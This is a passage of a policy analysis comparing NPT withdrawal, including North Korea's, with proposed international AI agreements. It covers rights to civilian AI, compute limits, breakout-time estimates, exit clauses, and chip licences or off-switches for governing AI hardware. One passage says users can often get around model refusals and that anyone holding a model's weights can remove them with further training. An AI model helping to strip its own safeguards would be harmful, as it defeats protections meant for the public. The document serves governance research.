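Withdrawal was on the agenda before the parties met in New York in April 2026. The Vienna Group of Ten's *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024), submitted by eleven countries including Australia, Canada and Sweden, listed "discouraging withdrawal" among its subjects. The conference agreed nothing on withdrawal because, for the third time in a row, it adopted no final document.

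The president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided on 22 May not to put his last draft forward. A main reason was its statement that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping criticism of Iran in the text. They said Iran rejected the statement and objected that the president had dropped an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its inspected plants. Iran, the party most likely to withdraw, left New York with no new obstacle to doing so.

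An agreement on withdrawal would have been unlikely even without that quarrel. *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026) describes the main changes in the draft of 21 May, from nuclear risk reduction to Ukraine, and withdrawal was not among them. The president had cut that draft from 93 operative paragraphs to 45 to try to find a text everyone could accept.

The session of 18 May shows how sensitive the related subject of peaceful use had become. One paragraph of the draft repeated Article IV's "inalienable right", and the next, also on peaceful use, no longer included the words "in conformity with the Treaty", which had appeared in an earlier version. Australia, France, Germany, Spain, the Netherlands and others wanted such wording restored, and most of them asked for "in conformity with all the provisions of the Treaty". According to a transcript in the United Nations' *Review Conference of the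 Parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (2026), Egypt replied for the Arab Group that such additions gave an impression of "conditionality", which it completely opposed. Brazil said peaceful use needed no conditions, and the Philippines warned against reinterpreting the treaty's text. Russia said that anyone who wanted additions would have to revise the treaty itself, which it did not think worth doing.

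Iran refused any change to the two paragraphs. It also asked for a sentence elsewhere saying that safeguards must not hamper a country's economic or technological development, which is close to the wording of Article III. These governments were defending what they had signed, and Article IV already ties the right to Articles I and II. But the European proposal of 2005 would place a much heavier condition on the right than the phrase they resisted, because a state's own peaceful plants would stay under inspection even after it left the treaty. The parties take such decisions by consensus, so any one of these governments could block the proposal.

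## Whether a right to civilian AI would let states accumulate capability, 2023 to 2026

No known treaty guarantees states a right to civilian AI. Several governments have claimed a similar right in non-binding declarations, and researchers have drafted an agreement that would let states keep many uses of AI while giving up the most dangerous. These texts give some idea of what an AI version of Article IV might contain and what a state could keep if it left such a treaty.

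### Claims to an equal right

China made the claim closest to Article IV. In the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), its Ministry of Foreign Affairs declared that every state, regardless of its size or how it is governed, has "equal rights to develop and use AI". The ministry opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The United States had extended its controls on AI chip exports to China that same week.

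China has repeated the claim since. The United Nations circulated the initiative as an official document, and China (2025) submitted it again to a UN commission on science and technology. At the Paris AI summit of February 2025, the United States stressed the freedom to develop the most advanced AI, the European Union regulation, and China equitable rights to development, according to *China's Perspectives on Global AI Governance* (2025), a National University of Singapore briefing. In July 2026 China submitted a position paper on cyber governance to another UN meeting, as Tao and Sun (2026) reported in *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* for the state-run *Global Times*.

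Other international texts are more cautious, and a government can support their aims without taking on an obligation to supply chips to any other country. The leaders of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India and China, asked in July 2025 for AI governance that meets the needs of all countries and respects sovereignty. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance has a mandate to help close "digital divides" (quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*). Delegations from 163 countries attended its first meeting in July 2026, where access, skills and infrastructure were recurring themes (CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*).

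Later that month, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes its purpose as promoting cooperation and the "beneficial, safe and fair" development of AI. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists "increasing access to AI technologies and services" among its objectives. Neither account mentions a right that a member could invoke against a supplier. Iran, which has repeatedly threatened to leave the NPT, signed on 31 July along with Brunei, Togo, Sudan and Vietnam, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

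Article IV of the NPT ties the right to peaceful nuclear energy to a promise not to build weapons. China's initiative claims an equal right to AI but sets no forbidden level of AI, so a state with that right would have no limit to "break out" of. The North Korean problem would arise only if governments agreed to ban some AI work and wrote the equal right into the same agreement.

### What arms control treaties offer their members

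The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons but gives its parties the right to make and use toxic chemicals for any purpose it does not prohibit. The parties also promise not to hamper trade in chemicals for such purposes. But the convention limits each party to one tonne in total of the most dangerous group of chemicals, which includes nerve agents, while the NPT sets no limit on plutonium under safeguards.

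An AI agreement could copy either model. The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than humans at every mental task. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a full draft with commentary and modelled its preamble on the NPT's, which holds that the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology should be available to all parties.

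The proposed agreement offers several benefits to states that join. Members could own large numbers of AI chips and buy more from each other, while non-members would normally be refused. Members might also get access to shared AI infrastructure, so fewer would want an independent programme. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a parallel version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds voluntary funding for safety research and for beneficial uses of safe AI, loosely modelled on the IAEA's network of nuclear security support centres.

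### What the 2025 draft would allow

The draft regulates both chips and training. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The scale of training is usually counted in FLOP, which are individual arithmetic operations. Chips are counted in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
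|---|---|
| Running existing models | Allowed, with monitoring at large sites |
| Training with up to 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors approve it in advance |
| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned, apart from special exceptions |
| Further training of older models with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Keeping up to 16 H100-equivalents together | Allowed without monitoring |
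| Keeping more than 16 together | Allowed only at declared and monitored sites |
| Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis | Allowed and encouraged |
| Research on better general training methods or AI chips | Restricted or banned |

The limit of 10^24 FLOP is low by the standards of 2025. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the front of the field at the time, took about three times as much compute. Scher and colleagues set the limit low to leave a margin of safety, because nobody can predict before training what a model will be able to do.

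The proposed threshold for monitoring is 16 chips because a group that small would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP but two years to reach 10^24. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Owners of larger groups would keep their chips but might have to move them to a monitored data centre and use them remotely.

The special exceptions cover things such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety tests, and could allow training above 10^24 FLOP under supervision. In the parallel version, an exception needs a two-thirds vote of a fifteen-member council. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the agreement's technical body grants exceptions, and the United States or China can veto them.

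These are all permissions that the technical body could narrow. It could lower the training limits, and owners would have to switch off any group of chips whose use inspectors could not determine. A state with an "inalienable right" would have grounds to resist both measures. The NPT's parties quarrelled in May 2026 over a single phrase qualifying their right to peaceful nuclear energy, so a proposal to cut a guaranteed training limit would probably meet much stronger resistance.

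The draft sets no limit on how many monitored chips one member may own. Its governing council is allowed but not required to cap the world's annual production to prevent stockpiling. In this respect the draft resembles the NPT more than the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### Using, owning and training

A right to civilian AI could cover using models hosted abroad, owning chips to run models at home, or training new models. A state that left the agreement would keep very different things in each case.

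With hosted models, people in one state send requests to a data centre in another country and receive answers. If the state withdraws, the host can cut it off the same day, but the state keeps the answers it has already received and people who are good at using AI. It could use the answers to help train its own model if it had the chips. Renting out chips by the hour is riskier for the other parties than renting out access to a model, because a customer can train a model on rented chips and download the weights. A guarantee of hosted access would therefore have to specify whether it covered models or chips.

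A state that runs models at home needs chips, a data centre, electricity, engineers and a copy of each model's weights, and it would still have all of them on the day it withdrew. It could also start training models, since the same chips can be used for training and for running them. Scher and colleagues note that, with the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does. Inspectors could therefore require slow cables. A departing state would have to replace them before a large training run, which would take time but no new technology. Light-water reactors offer similar protection, since they make the prohibited use less convenient without ruling it out.

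Very few countries can make advanced AI chips. Under the draft, sales between members have a "presumption of approval", so a state that withdrew might have bought almost all its chips from other members, with their consent, because it was a member. The phrase "under treaty protection" would describe such a state better than it describes North Korea, which built most of Yongbyon itself.

A right to train models would also let states build up skill. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people in the world can contribute to the research they want to restrict. The parallel draft cites David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a leading model with a huge budget. Every national training programme would add to these numbers. Its smaller, permitted training runs would also let engineers practise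 for larger ones by preparing data, testing code and learning to keep thousands of chips working together.

| What a departing state keeps | Right to hosted use | Right to own chips and run models | Right to train models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | No | Yes | Yes |
| Model weights | No | Copies of other developers' models | Those copies and its own models |
| Skilled people | Users | Users and operators | Users, operators and researchers |
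| Training methods | Published ones | Published ones | Published ones and its own |

### How quickly a departing state could train a model

Suppose a state leaves with 10,000 H100-equivalents. Each can perform about 990 trillion operations per second, but chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they reach 40% of that:

10,000 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10^18 operations per second

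10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^18) ≈ 250,000 seconds, or about three days

| Training run | With 10,000 H100-equivalents | With 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 290 days | 29 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 8 years | 290 days |

Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilization and a less precise number format, which doubles the chips' speed. On their assumptions, each of these times would be 60% shorter.

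At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per chip, 10,000 chips would cost about $310 million and 100,000 about $3.1 billion, excluding buildings and power. The contract for KEDO's two reactors in North Korea was worth about $4.2 billion. Many governments could therefore afford 100,000 chips, if they could find a seller.

Reprocessing takes longer than the shortest of these training runs. The IAEA estimates that a well-prepared state would need one to three months to turn plutonium in used fuel into metal bomb parts, and North Korea said it took five and a half months to reprocess its 8,000 rods. A state with 10,000 chips could exceed the draft's training limit in three days.

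But a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not equivalent to a bomb. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expected danger, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above it, many with weights that anyone can download. The time needed to make a bomb should be compared with the time needed to train a dangerous model, but nobody knows how much computing that would take. If it took 10^26 FLOP, the reporting threshold in a 2023 American executive order on AI, a state with 10,000 chips would need longer than North Korea needed to reprocess all its fuel. A state with 100,000 chips would need about a month, roughly the time North Korea's plant would have taken to separate enough plutonium for one bomb. If it took 10^27 FLOP, 10,000 chips would probably wear out before they finished training the model.

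The estimates leave out failed runs, data collection and testing, so they are too short for a beginner. They fit a state that already did this work while it was a member, much as the IAEA's figures assume a state that has already practised. They also assume that the state still has its chips, which the draft's exit clause is meant to prevent.

### Running a model needs no conversion

A state that already has the weights of a dangerous model does not need to train one, so the breakout time for this kind of danger is close to zero. North Korea, by contrast, had to reprocess its fuel rods before it could use them in a weapon. A government that uses a capable model to find faults in its own computer networks could use the same model, on the same chips, to find faults in another country's. Developers train their models to refuse some harmful requests, but users can often get around the refusals,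 and anyone who has the weights can remove them with a little further training.

While the state is a member, inspectors might notice such use. Many AI companies already watch for customers who seek help with biological weapons. But Scher and colleagues think it is much harder to check what a running model is doing than to check whether someone is training one. They concentrated on training because running the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence. That judgement is harder to defend for the models of late 2026. Scher and colleagues write that once a model exists that is dangerous to run, governments would also have to control its use, with more intrusive inspections.

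The right to own chips and run models may now be more dangerous than the right to train models, depending on which models a state is allowed to hold. Under an agreement from 2020, it would have been modest by comparison.

### Why a fixed limit becomes weaker

The plutonium needed for a bomb changes little from year to year, but the computing needed for a given AI capability falls quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it drops by a factor of three each year as developers find better methods. At that rate, a limit of 10^24 FLOP set in late 2025 would by late 2026 allow a model as capable as one that needed 3 × 10^24 FLOP when the limit was set. DeepSeek-V3 used that amount, so the limit would have prohibited it. After a little over four years, the same limit would allow a model as capable as one that initially needed 10^26 FLOP.

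The threshold for monitoring has the same problem. To give the same protection, it would have to fall from 16 chips to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. Inspectors would then have to monitor single chips and, before long, ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable even if it were possible. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design that most current language models use, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

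To address this, the draft would ban research that makes training more efficient and let the technical body lower the limits. A guaranteed right to train would interfere with both measures. People who train models learn to do it more efficiently, so a guarantee of 10^24 FLOP would allow more capable models each year. A guarantee defined by a model's capabilities would be more stable, but nobody can yet reliably predict those capabilities before training.

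### How the two kinds of assets compare

| | North Korea's nuclear programme | An AI programme under an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Main plant | Reactors and a reprocessing plant that can work for decades | Chips that last a few years, in data centres that last longer |
| Origin of the plant | Mostly home-built | Mostly imported |
| Product | Plutonium, which inspectors can weigh and seal | Weights, which anyone with access can copy |
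| Step to prohibited use | Weeks or months of chemical separation | None to run a model, hours to years to train one |
| Amount that matters | 4 to 8 kg of plutonium per bomb | Unknown |
| People and methods | Stay in the country | Stay in the country |

Model weights are much harder for inspectors to track than plutonium. Nuclear accounting works because a kilogram that leaves one building has to be somewhere else, and in 1992 even North Korea's waste showed that its plutonium declaration was inaccurate. Copying a model's weights leaves the original intact and produces no waste. Inspectors could count a state's chips with some confidence, but they could never prove that it had deleted its last copy of a model.

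### Objections to the comparison

AI chips are much harder to make than the reactor North Korea built from a 1950s design. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed to make them, and two or three companies dominate the specialized memory they use. A state that left an AI treaty would have trouble replacing its chips, which last only a few years. North Korea's fuel rods lost hardly any of their plutonium during eight years under seal, but a stock of AI chips sealed for that long would fall far behind everybody else's. A freeze like the Agreed Framework would therefore work better for AI than it did for plutonium.

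This is a good reason to expect a departing state to weaken over time, but it might achieve its aims first. If its 10,000 chips lasted four years, they could perform about 5 × 10^26 operations, enough for five training runs of 10^26 FLOP. The resulting weights would outlast the chips and could run on far fewer of them. Chip supply may also become less concentrated, as China was already building its own supply chain in 2025. Scher and colleagues worry especially about a country that joins, builds a chip industry and then withdraws. Their draft would therefore restrict sales of chip-making machines much more than sales of chips. The United States and China would both have to approve each machine sale, based partly on the risk that the buyer would withdraw.

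The leading states do not need a right to civilian AI to accumulate capability. The United States and China already have the chips, models and researchers, and either could do more damage by leaving than any state that had relied on a guarantee. The draft at least applies the same training limits to them as to everyone else, whereas the NPT lets five states keep their weapons. A right would matter mainly to countries further behind. Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that if only the United States and China stopped, the next competitor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. A right to own chips and train models would help such countries close the gap. The NPT survived the loss of North Korea, but if a single superintelligence would endanger everyone, as Scher and colleagues believe, an AI agreement could not withstand even one such departure.

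Hosted access to models run abroad might satisfy a right to civilian AI without giving a state any facilities of its own. Most of the civilian benefits, such as better medical advice or software, come from using a model, and a hospital gains little from having the chips in the same country. Mohamed ElBaradei's 2003 proposal to put enrichment and reprocessing under multinational control rested on similar reasoning. Technically, hosted access is the best answer to the North Korean problem, because a state that withdrew from the agreement would keep very little.

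A host can cut off a customer for reasons unrelated to the agreement, and may be able to read what the customer sends. North Korea waited decades for foreign power reactors that never came, and lost its oil deliveries in 2002. A government that knows this history may prefer to own its chips. China's initiative claims a right to "develop" AI as well as use it, and BRICS leaders want governance that respects sovereignty, so hosted access alone would not meet their demands. Hosted access would be more attractive if several countries hosted the models and promised not to interrupt service unless the customer was found to have broken the agreement, though some states would still refuse it.

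The strongest argument for offering a broader right is that without one, some states would stay out of an agreement and nobody would inspect them. The prospect of a power station helped draw North Korea into the NPT, and membership eventually brought inspectors to Yongbyon. If the NPT had banned civilian reactors, North Korea would have had little reason to join. Scher and colleagues accept this logic and describe the freedom to own and use chips as a "positive incentive" for joining.

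But the parties to an AI agreement would have more bargaining power than the parties to the NPT had. A state with its own uranium could build a reactor outside the NPT, as North Korea was doing before it joined. Chips would be hard to get outside an AI agreement if the main suppliers were all members and kept to the rules. The parties could therefore attract new members while offering less than a full right to own chips and train models. How much less would depend on how long they controlled the supply.

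The suppliers could also insist that inspections come first, which the NPT's parties failed to do with North Korea. Under the draft, each member would have 120 days to declare its large groups of chips and move them to monitored sites. If a member missed that deadline, the suppliers could stop shipping it chips. The NPT's parties had no comparable way to stop work on a reactor that North Korea was building for itself.

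## Withdrawal terms proposed for AI agreements, 2025 and 2026

Suppliers can refuse to sell more chips to a state that leaves an AI agreement, but the state keeps the chips it already has unless the agreement requires it to give them up. Two proposals deal with withdrawal directly. Article XV of the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 covers it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a workshop paper, proposes how states should loosen, end or leave a limit on AI training.

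| | NPT | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited since 1995 | Unlimited | Five years at first |
| Grounds for leaving | "Extraordinary events", as the state judges them | The same | "Extraordinary circumstances" |
| Notice | 3 months | 12 months | 4 months |
| What the state gives up | Nothing | Every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents, and its advanced chipmaking equipment | Nothing |
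| After it leaves | The treaty no longer applies | Members may still act against it, by force if necessary | Not covered |

Under Article XV, a departing state must use its year of notice to help inspectors certify that it will be unable to train or run dangerous AI after it leaves. It must either send its large groups of chips and its chipmaking equipment to a place approved by the agreement's Executive Council, or permanently disable them. Scher and colleagues say these requirements go beyond what they could readily find in earlier withdrawal clauses. Their article is looser than the NPT's in one respect, since the state does not have to explain what the extraordinary events are.

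A state that has left can also still face what the draft calls "protective actions", which include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Any member may take them if it has credible evidence that someone is working towards superintelligence in violation of the agreement. They are meant as a last resort, and the attacker has to state publicly what would make it stop. The other members promise not to retaliate.

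Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed, that some weaker states have not, and that no signatory can switch off another's chips. Signatories would then comply mainly to protect their reputations. During the first five years, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the training limit. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

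### What the notice period is for

The NPT's three-month notice period was meant to give the Security Council time to act. The notice periods in the two AI proposals serve different purposes, which is largely why one is three times as long as the other.

Finke proposes a withdrawal period of four months, kept short for the benefit of the state that leaves. In the scenario behind it, a country outside the agreement has bought enough chips for a training run at the limit and has started building a data centre for them. A member that wants to stay ahead needs to be free of the limit by the time the data centre is ready. The fastest gigawatt-scale data centre then planned was due to take 12 months, but Finke based the period on the fastest frontier data centre already completed, which had taken about four.

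That figure depends on how high the limit is. Finke assumes one that would occupy a single large American data centre. The limit of 10^24 FLOP in the draft by Scher and colleagues is much lower, and 10,000 H100s could reach it in three days. At 700 watts each, those chips draw:

10,000 × 700 W = 7 MW

That is less than a hundredth of a gigawatt. An outsider could probably fit them into an existing building in well under four months, so Finke's method would give a shorter notice period.

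The 12 months in Article XV are for the benefit of the states that stay, since inspectors need time to find, remove and check thousands of chips. Earlier treaties offer precedents for both lengths. Finke reports that four months would be at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements that the political scientists Koremenos and Nau analysed in 2010, so most of those agreements require longer. Finke also surveys several treaties individually. (The survey gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but Article X says three.)

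| Treaty | Notice | Who has left |
|---|---|---|
| NPT | 3 months | North Korea |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | Nobody |
| New START (nuclear arms) | 3 months | Nobody, but Russia suspended its participation |
| ABM Treaty | 6 months | United States |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement (climate) | 12 months, after the first three years | United States, twice |
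| Vienna Convention (ozone layer) | 12 months, after the first four years | Nobody |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years, after a first term of about 14 years | Japan |

States have left treaties with both short and long notice periods. Eight cases are too few to prove anything, but they don't suggest that a longer notice period deters a government that has decided to leave.

### A state that behaves like North Korea

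North Korea disabled the cameras at its fuel pond nineteen days before it announced its withdrawal. If a state with 10,000 H100-equivalents gave notice under Article XV and expelled the inspectors the same day, it would violate the agreement but keep its chips for the year-long notice period. It could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days. A long notice period helps the other members only while inspectors are still in the country, and after they leave, it mainly lets the state predict how long the others will wait.

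The draft does have faster procedures, under which a state must explain itself within days of a complaint and open a suspected site within 24 hours of the Executive Council calling for an inspection. A government that had just expelled inspectors would presumably ignore both. Protective actions would then be the main recourse, but they require credible evidence of work towards superintelligence, and expelling inspectors does not quite meet that standard. The state could still claim a civilian purpose, as North Korea did when it said it only wanted electricity. The drafters could close this gap by making expulsion count as evidence. Finke's terms offer no remedy, because the state would be free of its obligations after four months and keep all its chips, and the paper excludes disputed withdrawals from its scope.

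Article XV would also have discouraged another North Korean tactic. In 1993 North Korea gave notice of withdrawal, drew the United States into talks, and suspended the notice one day before it took effect, having dismantled nothing. A state that tried this under Article XV would have to shut down data centres while it negotiated. Under Finke's terms, it could still bluff without giving up much. Neither proposal has a rule on whether a state can suspend a notice and resume it ten years later, and any treaty should rule this out.

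North Korea was also in breach when it left. Neither proposal stops a violator from leaving, but under Article XV it would gain much less by leaving, since it would lose its chips and the other members could still act against it. Article XV is weak against a state that fails to dismantle its chips, because it places that duty within the one-year notice period and does not specify whether the duty continues if the chips are still running when the year ends. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a treaty provide that some duties survive withdrawal, so the drafters could also extend the duty to dismantle beyond the notice period.

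Nuclear return clauses would have missed nearly everything at Yongbyon because North Korea had built it itself. Article XV avoids this problem by covering all large groups of chips in a state's territory, whoever made them. It is also stricter than the European Union's 2005 proposal for the NPT, which would have let a departing state keep its plants under inspection. Other members would have some leverage over a state that imports its chips, because it will soon need replacements. A state with its own chip factories would have the least reason to cooperate, because it could make its own replacements and Article XV would require it to give up the factories' equipment as well.

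The last problem in the North Korean case was that the Security Council did nothing. The draft does not depend on the Council, because it lets any member take protective actions without a vote. This removes the veto, but members may still have other reasons not to act. In 1994, the United States was deterred from bombing Yongbyon by the likely consequences, which no treaty clause would have changed.

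The legal basis for using force against a state that has left is also doubtful. Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 test as a precedent for acting against a former party. But the Security Council imposed those sanctions, and its authority over North Korea rests on the UN Charter, not on the NPT. The draft instead invokes the right of self-defence, including pre-emptive self-defence. The Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers dispute how far it covers attacks that have not begun. Training a model bears little resemblance to an armed attack. Even if members promise not to object to each other's strikes, their promises cannot remove the rights of a state that never joined.

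Scher and colleagues also list the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent. But after the strikes, the IAEA could no longer verify Iran's enriched uranium, and Iranian lawmakers now cite the attacks as a reason to leave the NPT. In an AI agreement, a country could similarly cite another country's protective action as an extraordinary event that justifies withdrawal.

### Copied weights and small groups of chips

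Article XV covers equipment, which inspectors can count, but it can do little about copies of model weights. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to certify that the state will be unable to run dangerous models, but the draft's exemption for small groups of chips makes that very hard.

The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights and needs about 671 gigabytes of memory if each one takes up a byte. Sixteen H100s have:

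16 × 80 GB = 1,280 GB

A model of that size would therefore fit on a group of chips that Article XV lets a departing state keep. If such a model were dangerous, the state could continue running it, but only for a limited number of users.

A country could also have many chips spread across small groups. If 625 universities and companies each owned 16 H100s, they would have 10,000 in total. The parallel draft on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies forbids members to link such groups, or to split up larger ones to evade monitoring. But these owners would have bought their chips separately and lawfully, and a government that had left the agreement could requisition them all. It would need to buy fast networking equipment to train a large model on them. To prevent this, an agreement could require a departing state to give up small groups too once they contained more than a set number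 of chips in total.

### When the strongest members leave

The NPT survived the departure of North Korea, a small, poor country, but North Korea is not typical of the states that leave treaties. The others in Finke's survey that left or suspended their participation were the United States, Russia and Japan, each a leading military power of its time. Scher and colleagues mention another case, the American withdrawal in 2019 from a treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

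An AI agreement would probably have the same problem. The United States and China have the most to gain from leaving, and the draft gives them the most control over what happens if they do. They are the first two members of the Executive Council, which orders inspections by consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The parallel version requires only a majority of a fifteen-member council, so neither could block an inspection alone, but they may be less willing to sign it. Neither version explains how anyone would remove the data centres of a nuclear-armed superpower that withdrew.

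Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. If that is right, an agreement that froze the American lead might not last, because China could join while it needed foreign chips and leave once its own were good enough.

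A notice period gives rivals some protection. If China gave notice on a Monday and the United States did so on Tuesday, they would be free of the limits one day apart, provided neither cheated during the notice period. But the agreement would then be over, and Scher and colleagues want barriers to withdrawal partly because one departure might lead to others.

### Off-switches and expiring licences

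The exit safeguards discussed so far need either the departing state's cooperation or somebody willing to use force. Scher and colleagues mention three alternatives in their notes that they did not put in the draft:

- The United States and China could install off-switches in each other's large groups of chips, so that either could permanently shut down the other's.
- New chips could stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licences.
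- Countries could place important data centres in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if the owner left.

Chip licences would be the most direct answer to a state that expels inspectors on the first day. Each chip would hold an electronic licence with an expiry date, and would slow down or stop after that date unless other governments signed a new licence with secret keys they held. North Korea could cut the seals on its fuel pond without losing anything, but a state that broke off contact under this system would lose full use of its chips when their licences expired.

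The licences would have to be short. Using the earlier assumption that chips reach 40% of their maximum speed, a state could still do this much training after its last renewal:

| Licence period | With 10,000 H100-equivalents | With 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1 × 10^25 FLOP | 1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP |

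With 100,000 chips, the state could reach more than three times the draft's limit even under a daily licence. But a daily licence would prevent a run of 10^26 FLOP, which a monthly licence would barely allow.

As of 2026 these locks are mostly designs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey from April 2026, describes the most detailed plan for an off-switch, by the researcher James Petrie. His design would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each would control a piece of circuitry the chip needs, so disabling a few would not defeat the lock. Petrie warns that new hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture, and longer to displace older chips. If chips last about four years, a state could still have working chips without locks four years after the last one was sold. Software updates could add some tracking to existing chips sooner, but Scher and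 colleagues do not expect this to withstand a determined government.

The US Congress is still considering a more modest step, the Chip Security bill. As introduced in 2025, it would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location, which could help against smuggling but would not disable the chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists it among the bills that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, was asking Congress to pass.

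The harder question is who would have the power to shut down AI chips remotely. *How to Catch a GPU*, a July 2026 survey of enforcement methods, considers only technical feasibility, not objections about sovereignty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls the main objection to remote shutdown political, because many states would refuse to give one government that much power over them. One suggestion is to require several governments to agree before anyone can disable a chip, but nobody has worked out the details.

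That suggestion would bring back the Security Council's problem. If shutting down a state's chips takes unanimous agreement, one friendly government can keep them running, much as China shielded North Korea. If every key-holder must instead approve each renewal, any one of them can shut down the chips of a member that has done nothing wrong, cutting off the hospitals and businesses that rely on them. Requiring approval from most key-holders would be a reasonable compromise. Even so, the right to civilian AI would depend on other governments' approval every week, and a state that remembered how North Korea lost its oil shipments might see little value in such a right.

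Locks also work only in chips whose makers install them. A country that makes its own chips could leave the locks out, so licences would be least effective against the states that are Scher and colleagues' main concern.

### How hard leaving should be

An easy exit makes joining a treaty less risky, which is partly why American negotiators wanted a withdrawal clause in the 1963 test ban. Finke expects governments to want one for AI too, where their view of the risks and benefits may change faster than in other fields. Finke adds that a state with no acceptable way out is more likely to cheat. A formal withdrawal would give the other parties months of notice, whereas they might never discover a secret training run.

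Article XV makes this worse by discouraging open withdrawal. A state that gives notice has to surrender its chips and may attract attention from countries willing to bomb data centres. A government planning to build something forbidden might prefer to say nothing and hide a few thousand chips, since Scher and colleagues expect satellites to detect mainly sites with more than 10,000. The Iranian politician who thought a country should leave the NPT only after getting a bomb reasoned similarly.

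Members would also have good reasons to want to be able to withdraw. Under the draft, amendments take effect once the Executive Council agrees on them, so the United States and China could change the rules for everybody else. A member that disliked the new rules could only leave, and it would lose its data centres if it did.

How much strict exit terms deter a country from joining depends on what it already owns. A country with no large data centres risks little, because it would lose only chips it could hardly have bought as an outsider. A country with a big AI industry would risk losing that industry if it withdrew. Strict terms are therefore easiest to get from countries that resemble North Korea in 1985, and hardest to get from the United States and China. An agreement could require every departing state to give up the chips it bought from other members after joining, and require more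 only where the members could enforce it. This would have little effect on the leading powers, but the same is probably true of Article XV.

Finke's five-year term is another way to attract members, since they commit themselves for a shorter time. The cost is that all of them know when the limits may end. Finke accepts that developers could use the last years to prepare. Chips in civilian use would also become more dangerous as training methods improved. At the yearly rate that Scher and colleagues cite, the computing needed for a given capability would fall over the five years by a factor of:

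3^5 = 243

Restrictions on research, like those of Scher and colleagues, would slow this down, but Finke assumes a limit on computing alone.

Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of catching up. Finke bases this on the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the warships of five powers, and on the disputes over withdrawals from the ABM Treaty and the NPT. The naval treaty lasted through its first term, when no party had a right to leave. But Finke also records that several parties violated it, and when Japan gave notice, the treaty ended for everyone.

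Under the Vienna Convention, a state generally cannot leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause unless all the other parties consent. It can argue that circumstances have changed fundamentally, and Finke thinks a new rival outside the agreement might count as such a change. If the Non-Proliferation Treaty had had no withdrawal clause, North Korea could not have left legally in 2003. The IAEA would have kept its right to inspect, but it had been unable to enforce that right since 1993. Finke assumes that no signatory can switch off another's chips, so omitting the clause from an AI agreement would make leaving plainly illegal but not much harder.

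### The company proposals of late 2026

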